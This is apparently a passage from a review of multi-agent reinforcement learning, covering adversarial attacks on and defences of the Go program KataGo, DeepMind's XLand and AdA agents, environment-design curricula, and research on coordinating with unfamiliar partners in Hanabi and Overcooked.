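The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and the attacker then trained against the improved defender. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker still won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits. The separately trained attack in the table won only 4% at that level, so the defence made some attacks much harder. The final defender was also weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo.

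Finally, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a different type of network. KataGo and many other Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail for large groups. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, but it still lost 78% of games to an adapted cyclic adversary. The 467% in the table is so high because the transformer program had little training. Training it took 563 GPU-days, and adapting the existing adversary took about 409.

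Combining the two network types may help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a hybrid network cut the cyclic adversary's average chance of success from 70.4% to 23.9%. But the paper leaves other attacks to future work, and Tseng and colleagues found that known attacks are easier to defend against than new ones. KataGo's training site reported in September 2026 that training now uses new transformer models. The attacks described here predate these models, so they do not show whether the models have the same weakness.

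### Equilibrium and finite self-play

KataGo's losses do not contradict the theorem about equilibrium. An equilibrium policy must withstand every sequence of moves an opponent could choose, including bad ones. Self-play trains the network mostly on positions that two copies of the same player reach, and the network has to generalize from those to the rest. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions. KataGo had trained on about 57 million games when Wang and colleagues attacked it, and even at 300 moves per game, those games contained fewer than 20 billion positions.

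The missing positions matter more because training favours moves the network already rates highly instead of sampling positions evenly. If a trap needs ten unusual moves and the network gives each a 5% chance, two copies playing each other would produce the whole sequence about once in ten trillion games. The network would therefore never learn that the trap works or how to escape it.

The search formula has a similar bias. Suppose α is 1 and the favourite move has V = 0.6 and P = 0.5, while an unusual move starts with V = 0.5 and P = 0.001. If these are the only serious candidates, the search first tries the unusual move after about 11,000 visits. This helps to explain why more search makes KataGo less vulnerable but doesn't remove the vulnerability, especially if the network also misjudges the position when the search reaches it.

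Some direct evidence indicates that missing experience is part of the cause. In games against the first adversary, KataGo without search estimated that it was ahead by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network, which had trained on such positions, predicted the results almost perfectly, so a network of this type can learn to judge these positions when its training includes them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play discourages exploration because the program's only opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way. They have not proved that self-play is responsible, and their vision transformer result leaves open the possibility that the fault lies in deep learning more generally.

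*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tests whether self-play produces perfect play in games where researchers can calculate the correct moves. It uses Zhou and Riis's earlier distinction between champions, which beat their rivals, and experts, which can identify the correct move. Self-play rewards a program for being a champion. If both copies misjudge a position in the same way, each can still win half the games without correcting the error.

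Training against a varied population might close part of the gap, and both Go papers recommend trying it. Ding tested the idea in the fighting game Street Fighter, using league training and a related method, policy-space response oracles, which repeatedly adds a strong response to a mixture of existing policies. Both generally produced agents that were harder to exploit than one trained only against a fixed opponent. But a newly trained exploiter still learned to beat every agent more than half the time, so none had reached an equilibrium.

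### What this means for arms races

Jeff Clune argued that playing against an opponent cannot teach skills the game never requires. It may also fail to teach skills the game does require. Judging whether a ring of stones is safe is part of ordinary Go, and amateurs do it easily, yet KataGo did not learn it in 57 million games. If self-play leaves such gaps inside one game with fixed rules, there is little reason to expect the skills it produces to extend to different tasks.

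The nine-round experiment is also evidence about the manifesto's fifth premise, that the problems agents set each other become more varied and more difficult. The attackers kept finding new problems for the defender, and the defender retained what it had learned in earlier rounds. But every attacker used some form of the cyclic attack. Human players saw only subtle differences between these versions and found them all about equally easy to handle. The defender learned to counter each version without learning the general idea behind them. The attackers acquired an extreme form of exploitative skill that won against one program and was almost useless against anyone else.

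A defender of arms races can reply that people have blind spots too. Professionals used KataGo for three years without publicly exposing this weakness. The cyclic adversary found it by playing about a million games against an opponent that could not learn, which would take a person playing ten games a day 277 years. Nobody has tested a human champion this way, and a champion who could not learn might also have weaknesses that a beginner could exploit.

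This is a fair objection to treating perfect robustness as a requirement for intelligence, but the programs' mistakes still differ in kind from human ones. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if it does not lose in situations where an ordinary skilled person, taking over without hindsight, would reliably do better. None of the programs they tested meets this standard, because even an amateur can defend against the attacks almost every time. The million games needed to find an attack also have to be played only once. Pelrine learned the attack from game records and then used it repeatedly against a program he had no special access to.

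A human professional who lost to a ring of stones would probably be more careful in the next game, but a program with fixed weights can lose the same way again. Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

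## XLand: training across many games for general ability

The agents trained on hide-and-seek, StarCraft II and Go kept meeting new strategies, but the rules of their game never changed. DeepMind's XLand project varied the games too. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes training agents on hundreds of thousands of small games with varying surroundings and co-players, then testing them on games they had never played. It is the most direct attempt to produce general ability by varying tasks and co-players together.

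### Worlds, games and co-players

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is a simulated 3D arena with walls, ramps and raised floors, plus movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or sends an object or another player back to its starting point.

Each XLand game has up to three players, each with a goal. Goals consist of simple relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something, joined by "and", "or" and "not". In hide-and-seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. A player earns one point for every step in which its goal is true, and an episode has 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed. The agent sees a first-person picture and its own goal, but not the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to judge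 from the picture whether it has succeeded.

An agent's best strategy depends on its co-players, even when the world and the goals stay the same. For example, an agent that has to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere should normally fetch the nearer one. If a co-player runs off with the purple sphere, the agent should go for the yellow one, and if the co-player attacks on sight, the agent should keep out of view.

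Stooke and colleagues estimate that there are more than 10¹⁶ floor plans of nine by nine tiles and more than 10³⁷ two-player games. To measure how competitive a game is, they list every combination of true and false relations that rewards at least one player, and calculate the share in which at least one player gets no reward. Suppose one player wants to hold a yellow sphere and the other wants to be near a yellow pyramid. Three combinations reward someone and only one of them rewards both, so the game's competitiveness is 2/3. Hide-and-seek scores 1, and a game in which both players have the same goal scores 0. The measure is crude, because the sphere and pyramid game scores 2/3 even though its players need not get in each other's way.

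### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

Most random tasks from such a large space are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything, so XLand filters them. The agent and a control player that moves at random each play every candidate task ten times. A task goes into training only if the agent rarely scores high, the agent nearly always beats the control player, and the control player does badly.

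Stooke and colleagues give example thresholds under which the agent must never score above 450 and must beat the control player by more than 2 points every time, while the control player must average below 5. The four tasks here are invented to illustrate these thresholds.

| Candidate task | Agent's scores | Control player's average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 every time | 0 | Reject: too hard |
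| B | 500 to 800 | 1 | Reject: too easy |
| C | 100 to 300 | 60 | Reject: random moves often succeed |
| D | 20 to 300 | 1 | Accept |

The thresholds also change during training. Several agents train side by side, each with its own thresholds. From time to time the system compares two agents. If one is clearly better, the system replaces the other with a copy of it and slightly alters the copy's thresholds. The filter was the most important of the parts of the method that the researchers tested. Without it, the agents' scores on their weaker games fell by about 65%.

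### Five generations

DeepMind trained five generations of agents. From the second generation on, new networks learned partly by imitating the choices of the previous generation's best agent. That agent also joined the pool of co-players, which at first contained only a player that stood still and one that moved at random. The fifth generation overtook the fourth even when the researchers kept training the fourth for just as long.

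An agent that cannot see its reward has reason to avoid changing the world, since any change might undo a success it has not noticed. The researchers therefore rewarded the first two generations for reaching the goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again. This taught the agents to get at least some reward in most games, though not to play well. Later generations trained on the ordinary reward.

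According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent's training covered 3.4 million tasks and 200 billion steps, which would take about 850 years at normal speed.

### Scoring without a common scale

A score of 300 may be excellent in one game and poor in another, so an average of raw scores would mean little. Stooke and colleagues divide the agent's score in each game by the score that the best mixture of a set of reference agents achieves there. They then sort these normalized scores from worst to best and compare agents at every percentile up to the median. One agent counts as better only if its score is at least as high at all of these percentiles and higher on at least one.

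For example, suppose one agent scores 100% in four games and 0% in six, while another scores 40% in all ten. Both average 40%, but the second counts as better because the first scores 0% at every percentile up to the median. The rule therefore favours broad ability over excellence in a few games.

| On the held-out test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward at all | 91% | 95% |
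| Score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

A median above 100% means the agent outperformed the reference agents, which came from earlier and simpler stages of the project. It does not show that the agent played nearly perfectly or outperformed people.

### Results on unfamiliar games

The test set had 1,678 combinations of world and game, each played with seven different co-players. Almost all the tasks where the agent earned nothing required it to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which even a human could not force. With the impossible tasks removed, the agent earned some reward in every one, though this is a low bar because a single step in the right state is enough.

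The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including capture the flag, and kept them out of training. The final agent averaged 585 points on them, at least 65% of the best possible score. In capture the flag, it learned to take the opponent's cube and usually found its way back to its base. In another task, it had to reach a pyramid on a raised floor in a world without ramps, a kind of world it had never seen in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the raised floor, froze the slab, and walked up it.

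This looks like tool use, but DeepMind cautions that it often appears accidental. The agent failed when it had to build several ramps. It also fell into a chasm it should have bridged, having never seen an inescapable place in training.

Stooke and colleagues then trained the agent for 100 million more steps on some of the hand-written tasks, which took about 30 minutes of computing. The percentages in this table are shares of 900 points.

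| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained only on the new task, for 100 million steps | 9% |
| XLand agent, no extra training | 39% |
| XLand agent, 100 million extra steps | 77% |

This is a much larger benefit than the hide-and-seek agents got from their earlier training. Those agents had played only one game, which suggests that variety helps skills to transfer. But the XLand agent also had 2,000 times as much earlier experience as the newcomer had in total. A fairer comparison would use an agent that had practiced one game for 200 billion steps.

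The new games shared XLand's physics, objects, controls and way of stating goals. They meet the background section's standard of having different rules, but they do not look very different from the training games.

### Cooperation and conflict

To study social behaviour, Stooke and colleagues saved 13 versions of the final agent during training and had every pair play each other in 1,000 worlds. One game was based on Chicken, a social dilemma in which trying to dominate benefits a player whose opponent gives way but is bad for both players if neither gives way. Later versions cooperated more when they played copies of themselves and dominated more when they played a very early version.

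The researchers suggest that cooperation is harder with a less capable partner. But an agent that exploits weak partners could make the same choices, so how often the agent cooperates cannot show which explanation is right. The trend towards cooperation also comes from games against a copy of the agent, which responds as the agent itself would. Partners from separate training runs would be a harder test.

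In another game, two players needed spheres for different floors, and the agent could choose one the other player did not want. Later versions of the agent avoided the conflict more often, although this did not necessarily raise their own reward. The agent was less able to influence other players. In one task, a co-player followed it, and it only had to lead that player onto the right floor. It failed at first but learned to do this after 30 minutes of extra training.

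### Adapting within minutes

The 100 million steps take thirty minutes to compute, but they equal about five months of play at normal speed. People learn small games much faster. DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports an agent called AdA that learns a new task without any change to its network's weights.

AdA trained in XLand 2.0, which has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. XLand 2.0 mainly added rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. The game can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment to discover it.

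AdA gets several attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets between attempts but the agent's memory does not, so the agent can use what it learned in one attempt to do better in the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the network over millions of tasks to use its memory in this way, an approach called meta-reinforcement learning because the agent learns how to learn. At test time the weights stay fixed, so any improvement within a task comes from memory alone.

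AdA adapted within minutes to hand-written tasks it had not trained on, about as fast as trained human players. It tried out possibilities, then refined a solution that worked. It could also do better after seeing a first-person demonstration. This adaptation is stronger evidence of general ability than a high score at the first attempt, because the agent coped with rules it could not have known in advance. However, the tasks were all in XLand, so the result does not show how AdA would do in a world with other kinds of objects and rules.

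### Varied tasks or adapting co-players

In the 2019 manifesto, new problems come from co-players, but XLand changed both the tasks and the co-players. Its co-players also adapted much less than those in hide-and-seek, because their policies were frozen within each generation and a new co-player joined only when the next generation began.

The ablation experiments do not fully separate the two influences. Stooke and colleagues removed the task filter, the copying of better agents and a special network design, but kept a varied pool of co-players. The filter also affects which co-players agents train with, since each candidate task includes them. From the third generation on, the filter selected stronger opponents and more competitive games without being explicitly programmed to.

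When the 13 saved versions played hide-and-seek against each other, the strongest hiders and seekers took turns improving as training went on, much like the two teams in OpenAI's experiment. But these versions had never trained against each other, and hide-and-seek was not among their training games. The researchers think the skills came from other tasks, such as games in which an agent had to see a player who was busy with something else. If so, training on varied tasks can produce progress that looks like an arms race without one taking place.

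The 2023 results support the same conclusion. The team attributes AdA's abilities to a large and varied set of tasks, a network with a long memory, and a curriculum of suitably difficult tasks. It does not list opponents that learn among the causes. A direct test would train two groups of agents on the same worlds and goals, one with co-players that learn and one with co-players that never change. Neither XLand project reports this comparison.

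### Designing environments instead of opponents

The main alternative to an autocurriculum is to generate the environments automatically, as Jeff Clune's group did with POET's evolving obstacle courses. POET can solve hard courses, but it produces a collection of agents with no clear way to combine their knowledge on an unseen course.

A later approach, unsupervised environment design, uses a single learner and searches for environments just beyond its ability. Its first well-known method, PAIRED, trains three networks. A generator builds an environment, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, both try to solve it. The generator and the antagonist are rewarded for the antagonist's lead over the protagonist. This lead estimates the protagonist's regret, which is how far its score falls short of the best achievable.

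| Environment | Antagonist | Protagonist | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 8 | 3 | 5 |

A generator rewarded for making the protagonist fail could build impossible environments. Rewarding it for regret removes this incentive, because no agent can score on an impossible task. PAIRED is also an autocurriculum in the manifesto's sense, since learning agents create challenges for each other, though one of them does this by building the environment rather than playing in it.

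PAIRED can go wrong when the generator finds an easier way to widen the gap. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) found that in a car-racing game, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Jiang's own method, Prioritized Level Replay, creates levels at random instead of training a generator. It estimates how much the agent could still learn from each level and trains again on the most promising ones. A later version selected racing tracks that looked more like tracks designed by people. AdA's training used a form of this method.

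Jiang's method significantly narrowed the gap between scores on training and unseen levels in 7 of the 16 video games in Procgen, which generates levels automatically, compared with choosing levels at random. This is some of the clearest evidence for the effect of task selection, because the agent plays alone and only the choice of levels differs. However, it tests transfer to new levels of the same game, which is a weaker test than XLand's, which uses new games.

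*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a method for two-player zero-sum games that selects environments and co-players together. It keeps a population of co-players and, for each one, a store of environments in which the learner has high regret. A small example with invented regret values shows why the environment and co-player should be chosen together.

| | Co-player 1 | Co-player 2 |
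|---|---|---|
| Track A | 6 | 5 |
| Track B | 1 | 9 |

Track A has the higher average regret of the two tracks, and co-player 2 has the higher average of the two co-players. Choosing the track and co-player separately therefore pairs track A with co-player 2, which gives a regret of 5, although track B with co-player 2 would give 9. Samvelyan measured the same kind of mismatch in a laser-tag game and a racing game. If the difficulty lies in the combination of task and co-player, there may be no single answer to how much of an agent's progress comes from each.

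### Curricula chosen by models that watch

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used models trained on human data to decide what an agent should practise. In OMNI-EPIC (2025), a language model picks tasks that a person would find interesting and writes the code for them. This method works only in simulators where new environments can be programmed.

*Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) uses a model that takes both text and video to recommend training tasks for agents controlling a small team of StarCraft units against the game's built-in AI. After each stage of training, the model receives a video of a game, the team's win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and recommends the next task, which is a combination of units and a difficulty level. In one case the team had never won, but the video showed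 it gaining a clear advantage before losing to the last enemy. The model kept the team on the same task, and its win rate rose to about 80%.

The researchers trained teams on 12 maps, then gave them further practice on three new maps. The table gives their win rates after that practice.

| How earlier tasks were chosen | 10 Marines against 11 | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side |
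|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| At random | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| By the model, without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| By regret estimates (better of two versions) | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| By the model, with video | 53% | 84% | 76% |

On the second and third maps, the model did much better with video than without it, so its general knowledge alone does not explain the gain. On the first map, results varied too widely across the five runs to show a clear difference. Teams trained from scratch, with settings tuned separately for each map, did better than the researchers' method on two of the three maps, but finding those settings had taken about 100 times as many steps per map as the whole curriculum.

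Pantè and colleagues call the result a multi-agent autocurriculum. The team's members learn together, but the enemy never learns, so new challenges come from the model's choice of tasks rather than from a rival's adaptation. The experiment is therefore further evidence for training on varied tasks, though only within one game.

SIMA 2, another DeepMind agent, uses Google's Gemini model to act in several 3D game worlds. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at NYU, notes in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* that earlier attempts to train systems to play multiple games had not succeeded. Games from different studios differ in controls, physics and appearance, which were the same across XLand's games. Gemini had learned from large amounts of human data before SIMA 2 played any of these games, so SIMA 2's breadth is not evidence that agents can become general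 by adapting to one another.

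## Hanabi and Overcooked: cooperating with strangers after self-play

XLand's test of cooperation paired agents with other versions of themselves. Researchers have studied cooperation with strangers, meaning people or agents from other training runs, mostly in games where all players want the same outcome. No player has a reason to exploit another, so a poor score comes from weak play or a failure to coordinate.

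Agents learn much less from self-play in these games than in Go. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Copies that compete keep setting each other new problems. In a cooperative game, once two copies have found a good way to work together, neither gains by trying something else on its own, so they stop exploring, even if a new partner might use one of many other good ways to play. The manifesto's claim that an agent has to keep learning because its co-players keep changing fails here, since the co-players have no reason to change.

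A partner's mistakes also do more harm than an opponent's. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent picks the option that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it picks the option that yields 8 points if its partner plays well, and it gets 1 when the partner blunders.

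### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game that isolates the problem. Two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they score its value, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. If they pull different levers, they score nothing.

An agent in self-play soon settles on one of the 1-point levers and scores 1 with its copy every time. A second training run does equally well with a different lever. Nothing distinguishes the nine levers, so each run's choice is a convention, a way of playing that works only because both players follow it. If each run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, agents from two separate runs match one time in nine, and their expected score is

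1/9 × 1 + 8/9 × 0 ≈ 0.11

The agents' score falls from perfect to 0.11 in cross-play, a test that pairs agents from separate training runs. The agents have not become any worse at the game.

Other-Play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues propose, changes what the agent trains against. The designer first lists the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers. Each training game then pairs the agent with a copy whose labels the algorithm has shuffled at random. If J is the expected score, π¹ and π² are the two players' policies and φ is a relabelling, the agent maximises

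the average over all φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

An agent that always pulls the third lever now meets a copy that pulls any of the nine with equal probability, so it scores 0.11 on average. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever meets a copy that does the same, because no shuffle moves that lever. It scores 0.9 both in training and with any other agent trained this way. Ordinary self-play would never choose this lever, since the copies can do better by agreeing on one of the others.

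People often use shared context to coordinate. Two friends who lose each other in New York, for example, may both think of the same landmark. Other-Play ignores labels and landmarks, and it works in the lever game only because one lever has a different value.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, so the maximum score is 25. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card out of order. A player can use one of the team's limited hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank, and experienced players infer more from a hint than its literal content.

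Self-play agents develop their own codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that hint "blue" to make a partner play its leftmost card. Hu and colleagues found that one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

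"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" compares four methods of training Hanabi agents, with twelve agents per method that vary in network design and random starting point. The first method is the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. The other three add one or both of two changes to SAD. One change is Other-Play, which shuffles the five colours separately for each player, and the other is an extra task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable.

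| Training method | Score with itself | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, while the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. Agents score almost the same in self-play whether or not they can work with strangers, so a high self-play score is no evidence of general cooperative skill.

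Card prediction helped more than Other-Play did alone. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards instead of on a private code. Other-Play shuffles the colours, which removes only the conventions that depend on which colour is which. An agent can still use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", as one of the team's agents did, and an agent from another run may give colour hints a different meaning. In some cases, Other-Play leaves several equally good policies. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds a rule for choosing between them, so that separately trained agents make the same choice.

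Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two bots. The players knew Hanabi but were not experts.

| Bot | Average score with people | Games in which the team lost all its lives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 9.15 | 85% |
| Trained with Other-Play and card prediction | 15.75 | 45% |

The Other-Play bot did better than the self-play bot on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two, but its score with people was still more than 6 points below its average with similar bots. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random starting point, yet it did badly with people. Cross-play between agents that share a method and a network design can therefore make them look more adaptable than they are.

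Agents that draw on human play have done better. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two such agents played with a diverse range of people, and both outscored human experts who had played for more than 500 hours. The experts still had a clear lead when playing with other experts, though each of these groups played few games. Experts also use conventions that work best with partners who know those conventions.

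### Overcooked with human partners

Overcooked is a video game about cooking in a team. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version that has since become a standard test. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and serve it for 20 points. There are five kitchens, which pose different problems. In one, the cooks have to walk around a ring, and they block each other unless they go in the same direction.

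The researchers compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in small populations, and agents trained with a model of human play. To build the human model, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a network on half of the recordings to imitate the players. They trained a second model on the other half to serve as a test partner. The self-play agents played very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the test partner.

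They then recruited 60 people online, and each person played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored clearly higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of the others in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over the agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01).

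Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games, mostly ones in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06).

The self-play agents had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited for the human to finish a soup there while the human was filling the bottom pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually tried to go one way and kept bumping into a human coming the other way until the human gave in. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and often let the person choose the route.

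People can also make up for a rigid partner. The gap in scores between agents was smaller with real people than with the simulated test partner, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. A team's score therefore doesn't show which member adapted, even when one is human.

### Training with a varied population

Collecting human games is expensive, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried to do without them in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages.

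In the first stage, 32 agents train separately by self-play, so they settle on different conventions. Three versions of each are saved: the untrained network, a version that scores about half as much as the finished agent, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners that differ in both conventions and skill. In the second stage, a new agent trains to cooperate with all of these partners. Their networks stay fixed, so the new agent has to adapt to them and cannot teach them its own habits.

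In AlphaStar's league, past versions guarded against forgetting, but here they represent partners who are still learning the game. Leaving them out greatly reduced performance. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game.

| Partner in the test | Trained with all three versions | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of varying skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
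| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The number of separately trained partners mattered less. Training with four of them and their earlier versions was enough for an agent to make 8.4 deliveries with the network that imitates people, and raising the number from 32 to 128 added only 0.2 deliveries. A pool of 12 partners at three levels of skill therefore prepared the agent better than 32 experts did.

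Training the partners separately also matters. Strouse and colleagues trained another population of 32 agents together, in random pairs, and these agents were worse partners for people than the Fictitious Co-Play agent. Agents that learn together tend to converge on the same conventions, so a large population can end up with little more variety than a single agent. Hu and colleagues had earlier trained a population for Hanabi, and its members also did badly in cross-play.

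The researchers tested their agents with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with changing partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a human model as Carroll and colleagues had proposed (p < 0.001 in each case). People also preferred it to the other agents, though its advantage over the agent trained with the human model was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). In kitchens with two pots, it split its use between them about as evenly as people do.

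Fictitious Co-Play's training covers different ways of reaching one goal, but a partner may also have preferences that the score doesn't reflect. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with orders for both onion and tomato soup, where a human decides to cook only tomatoes. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play ignores this and ruins the soup by adding onions to the human's pot. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents don't infer people's preferences in general, and that more complex games may need an impractically large population of training partners.

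### Training in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained by self-play in many different kitchens might have to learn more general ways to coordinate, and might then cooperate well without any human data. Jha and colleagues tested this idea with a method they call cross-environment cooperation. The agent trains only with a copy of itself, but the kitchen changes from game to game.

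The first experiment used a simpler game on a small grid. Two agents start on opposite sides. They lose 1 point in every step and earn 3 points in each step they spend on two different green squares. Ideal agents take three steps to reach their squares and then gain a net 2 points in each of the remaining 97 steps, for a total of 97 × 2 − 3 = 191. That is 0.955 of the 200 points they would get by standing on the squares for all 100 steps. Agents trained on varied starting positions and goals scored 0.931 with partners from other training runs, in an arrangement that none of them had trained on.

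In a harder version, the players could also earn the reward by standing on two different pink squares, which doubled the number of ways to succeed. The scores below are for pairs from separate runs.

| Training | The arrangement that one-task agents trained on | New arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play on one arrangement | 0.083 | 0.004 |
| Varied partners on one arrangement | 0.251 | 0.005 |
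| Self-play on many arrangements | 0.404 | 0.446 |

Agents trained with varied partners learned to adapt to a stranger, but only on tasks they had practised. Training on varied tasks helped with both new tasks and new partners, probably because a habit such as "move to the third square and press the button" fails when the squares move, so the agent has to learn what the task requires. The method still struggles when there are more ways to coordinate, as the drop from 0.931 to 0.404 shows.

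For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and trained every type of agent for 3 billion steps. They compared their method with Fictitious Co-Play and with E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict its partner's actions. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained by these two methods in a single kitchen scored zero, and the agents trained in many kitchens did best. The agents trained in many kitchens also had higher cross-play scores in the five original kitchens, which were not in their training set. But the generator takes each kitchen's walls from one of the five original layouts and moves only the equipment and the cooks, so the test kitchens were more familiar to these agents than they sound.

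Eighty people then played in the two hardest of the original kitchens. The agents trained in many kitchens scored higher than those trained by Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001) but lower than those trained by E3T, although the agents from both of those methods had trained in the test kitchens. People rated the agents trained in many kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues think that an agent that gives way to its partner can lose points if the partner has a poor plan. If so, the highest-scoring agent may not be the best partner, even when both players have the same goal.

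After 100 million more steps of self-play in one kitchen, the agents did better with new partners there but worse in the 100 new kitchens.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

The first attempt to combine the two kinds of variety failed. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's partly random partner to their own training, the average score in the original kitchens fell from about 131 to 28. They suspected that the combination needs larger networks and longer training.

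Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found a working way to combine varied partners with varied kitchens. They trained a population by self-play, as in Fictitious Co-Play, but each member practised in many kitchens. A new agent then learned to cooperate with fixed copies of these partners, again in many kitchens, and to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. Cross-play scores fell without this prediction task.

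In a small foraging game, two agents have to meet at the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play on many goal positions coped with new positions but lost points with new partners. With both a new partner and new positions, they scored about half as much as agents from the combined method. This qualifies the earlier finding, because changing the environment doesn't always prevent agents from forming private conventions. Even in Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues found that separately trained members of their population acted differently in the same situation. When holding an onion just below a pot, one group of agents usually moved left, and another moved up towards the pot.

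In a test with 73 people in the same two kitchens that Jha and colleagues had used, the combined method had the best average score, and people rated it the most adaptable. It beat the earlier many-kitchen agents and four population-based or partner-adaptive methods trained for each kitchen, among others. The test did not include E3T, which had scored highest with people in the earlier test, so it is unclear whether the combined method beats it too.

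### Recent results with people and language models

The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) learns a set of partner types and a response to each, then works out during the game which type it is playing with. In a demanding version of Overcooked, it outperformed earlier methods and worked well with people, but the paper limits its claim to new partners whose strategies resemble those in training.

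Agents still cooperate less well with people than with other agents. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played Overcooked with agents trained alongside varied, deliberately imperfect partners. Scores were generally lower than in games between agents, which the paper attributes to differences in the players' experience. Hanabi has a similar gap. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues call smooth coordination with people a significant open challenge. They trained stand-ins for human players on a large collection of human games, so that agents can be tested cheaply and repeatably. Other researchers can use the stand-ins only through a controlled online system and have just 3,079 human games to learn from, which favours methods that need little human data.

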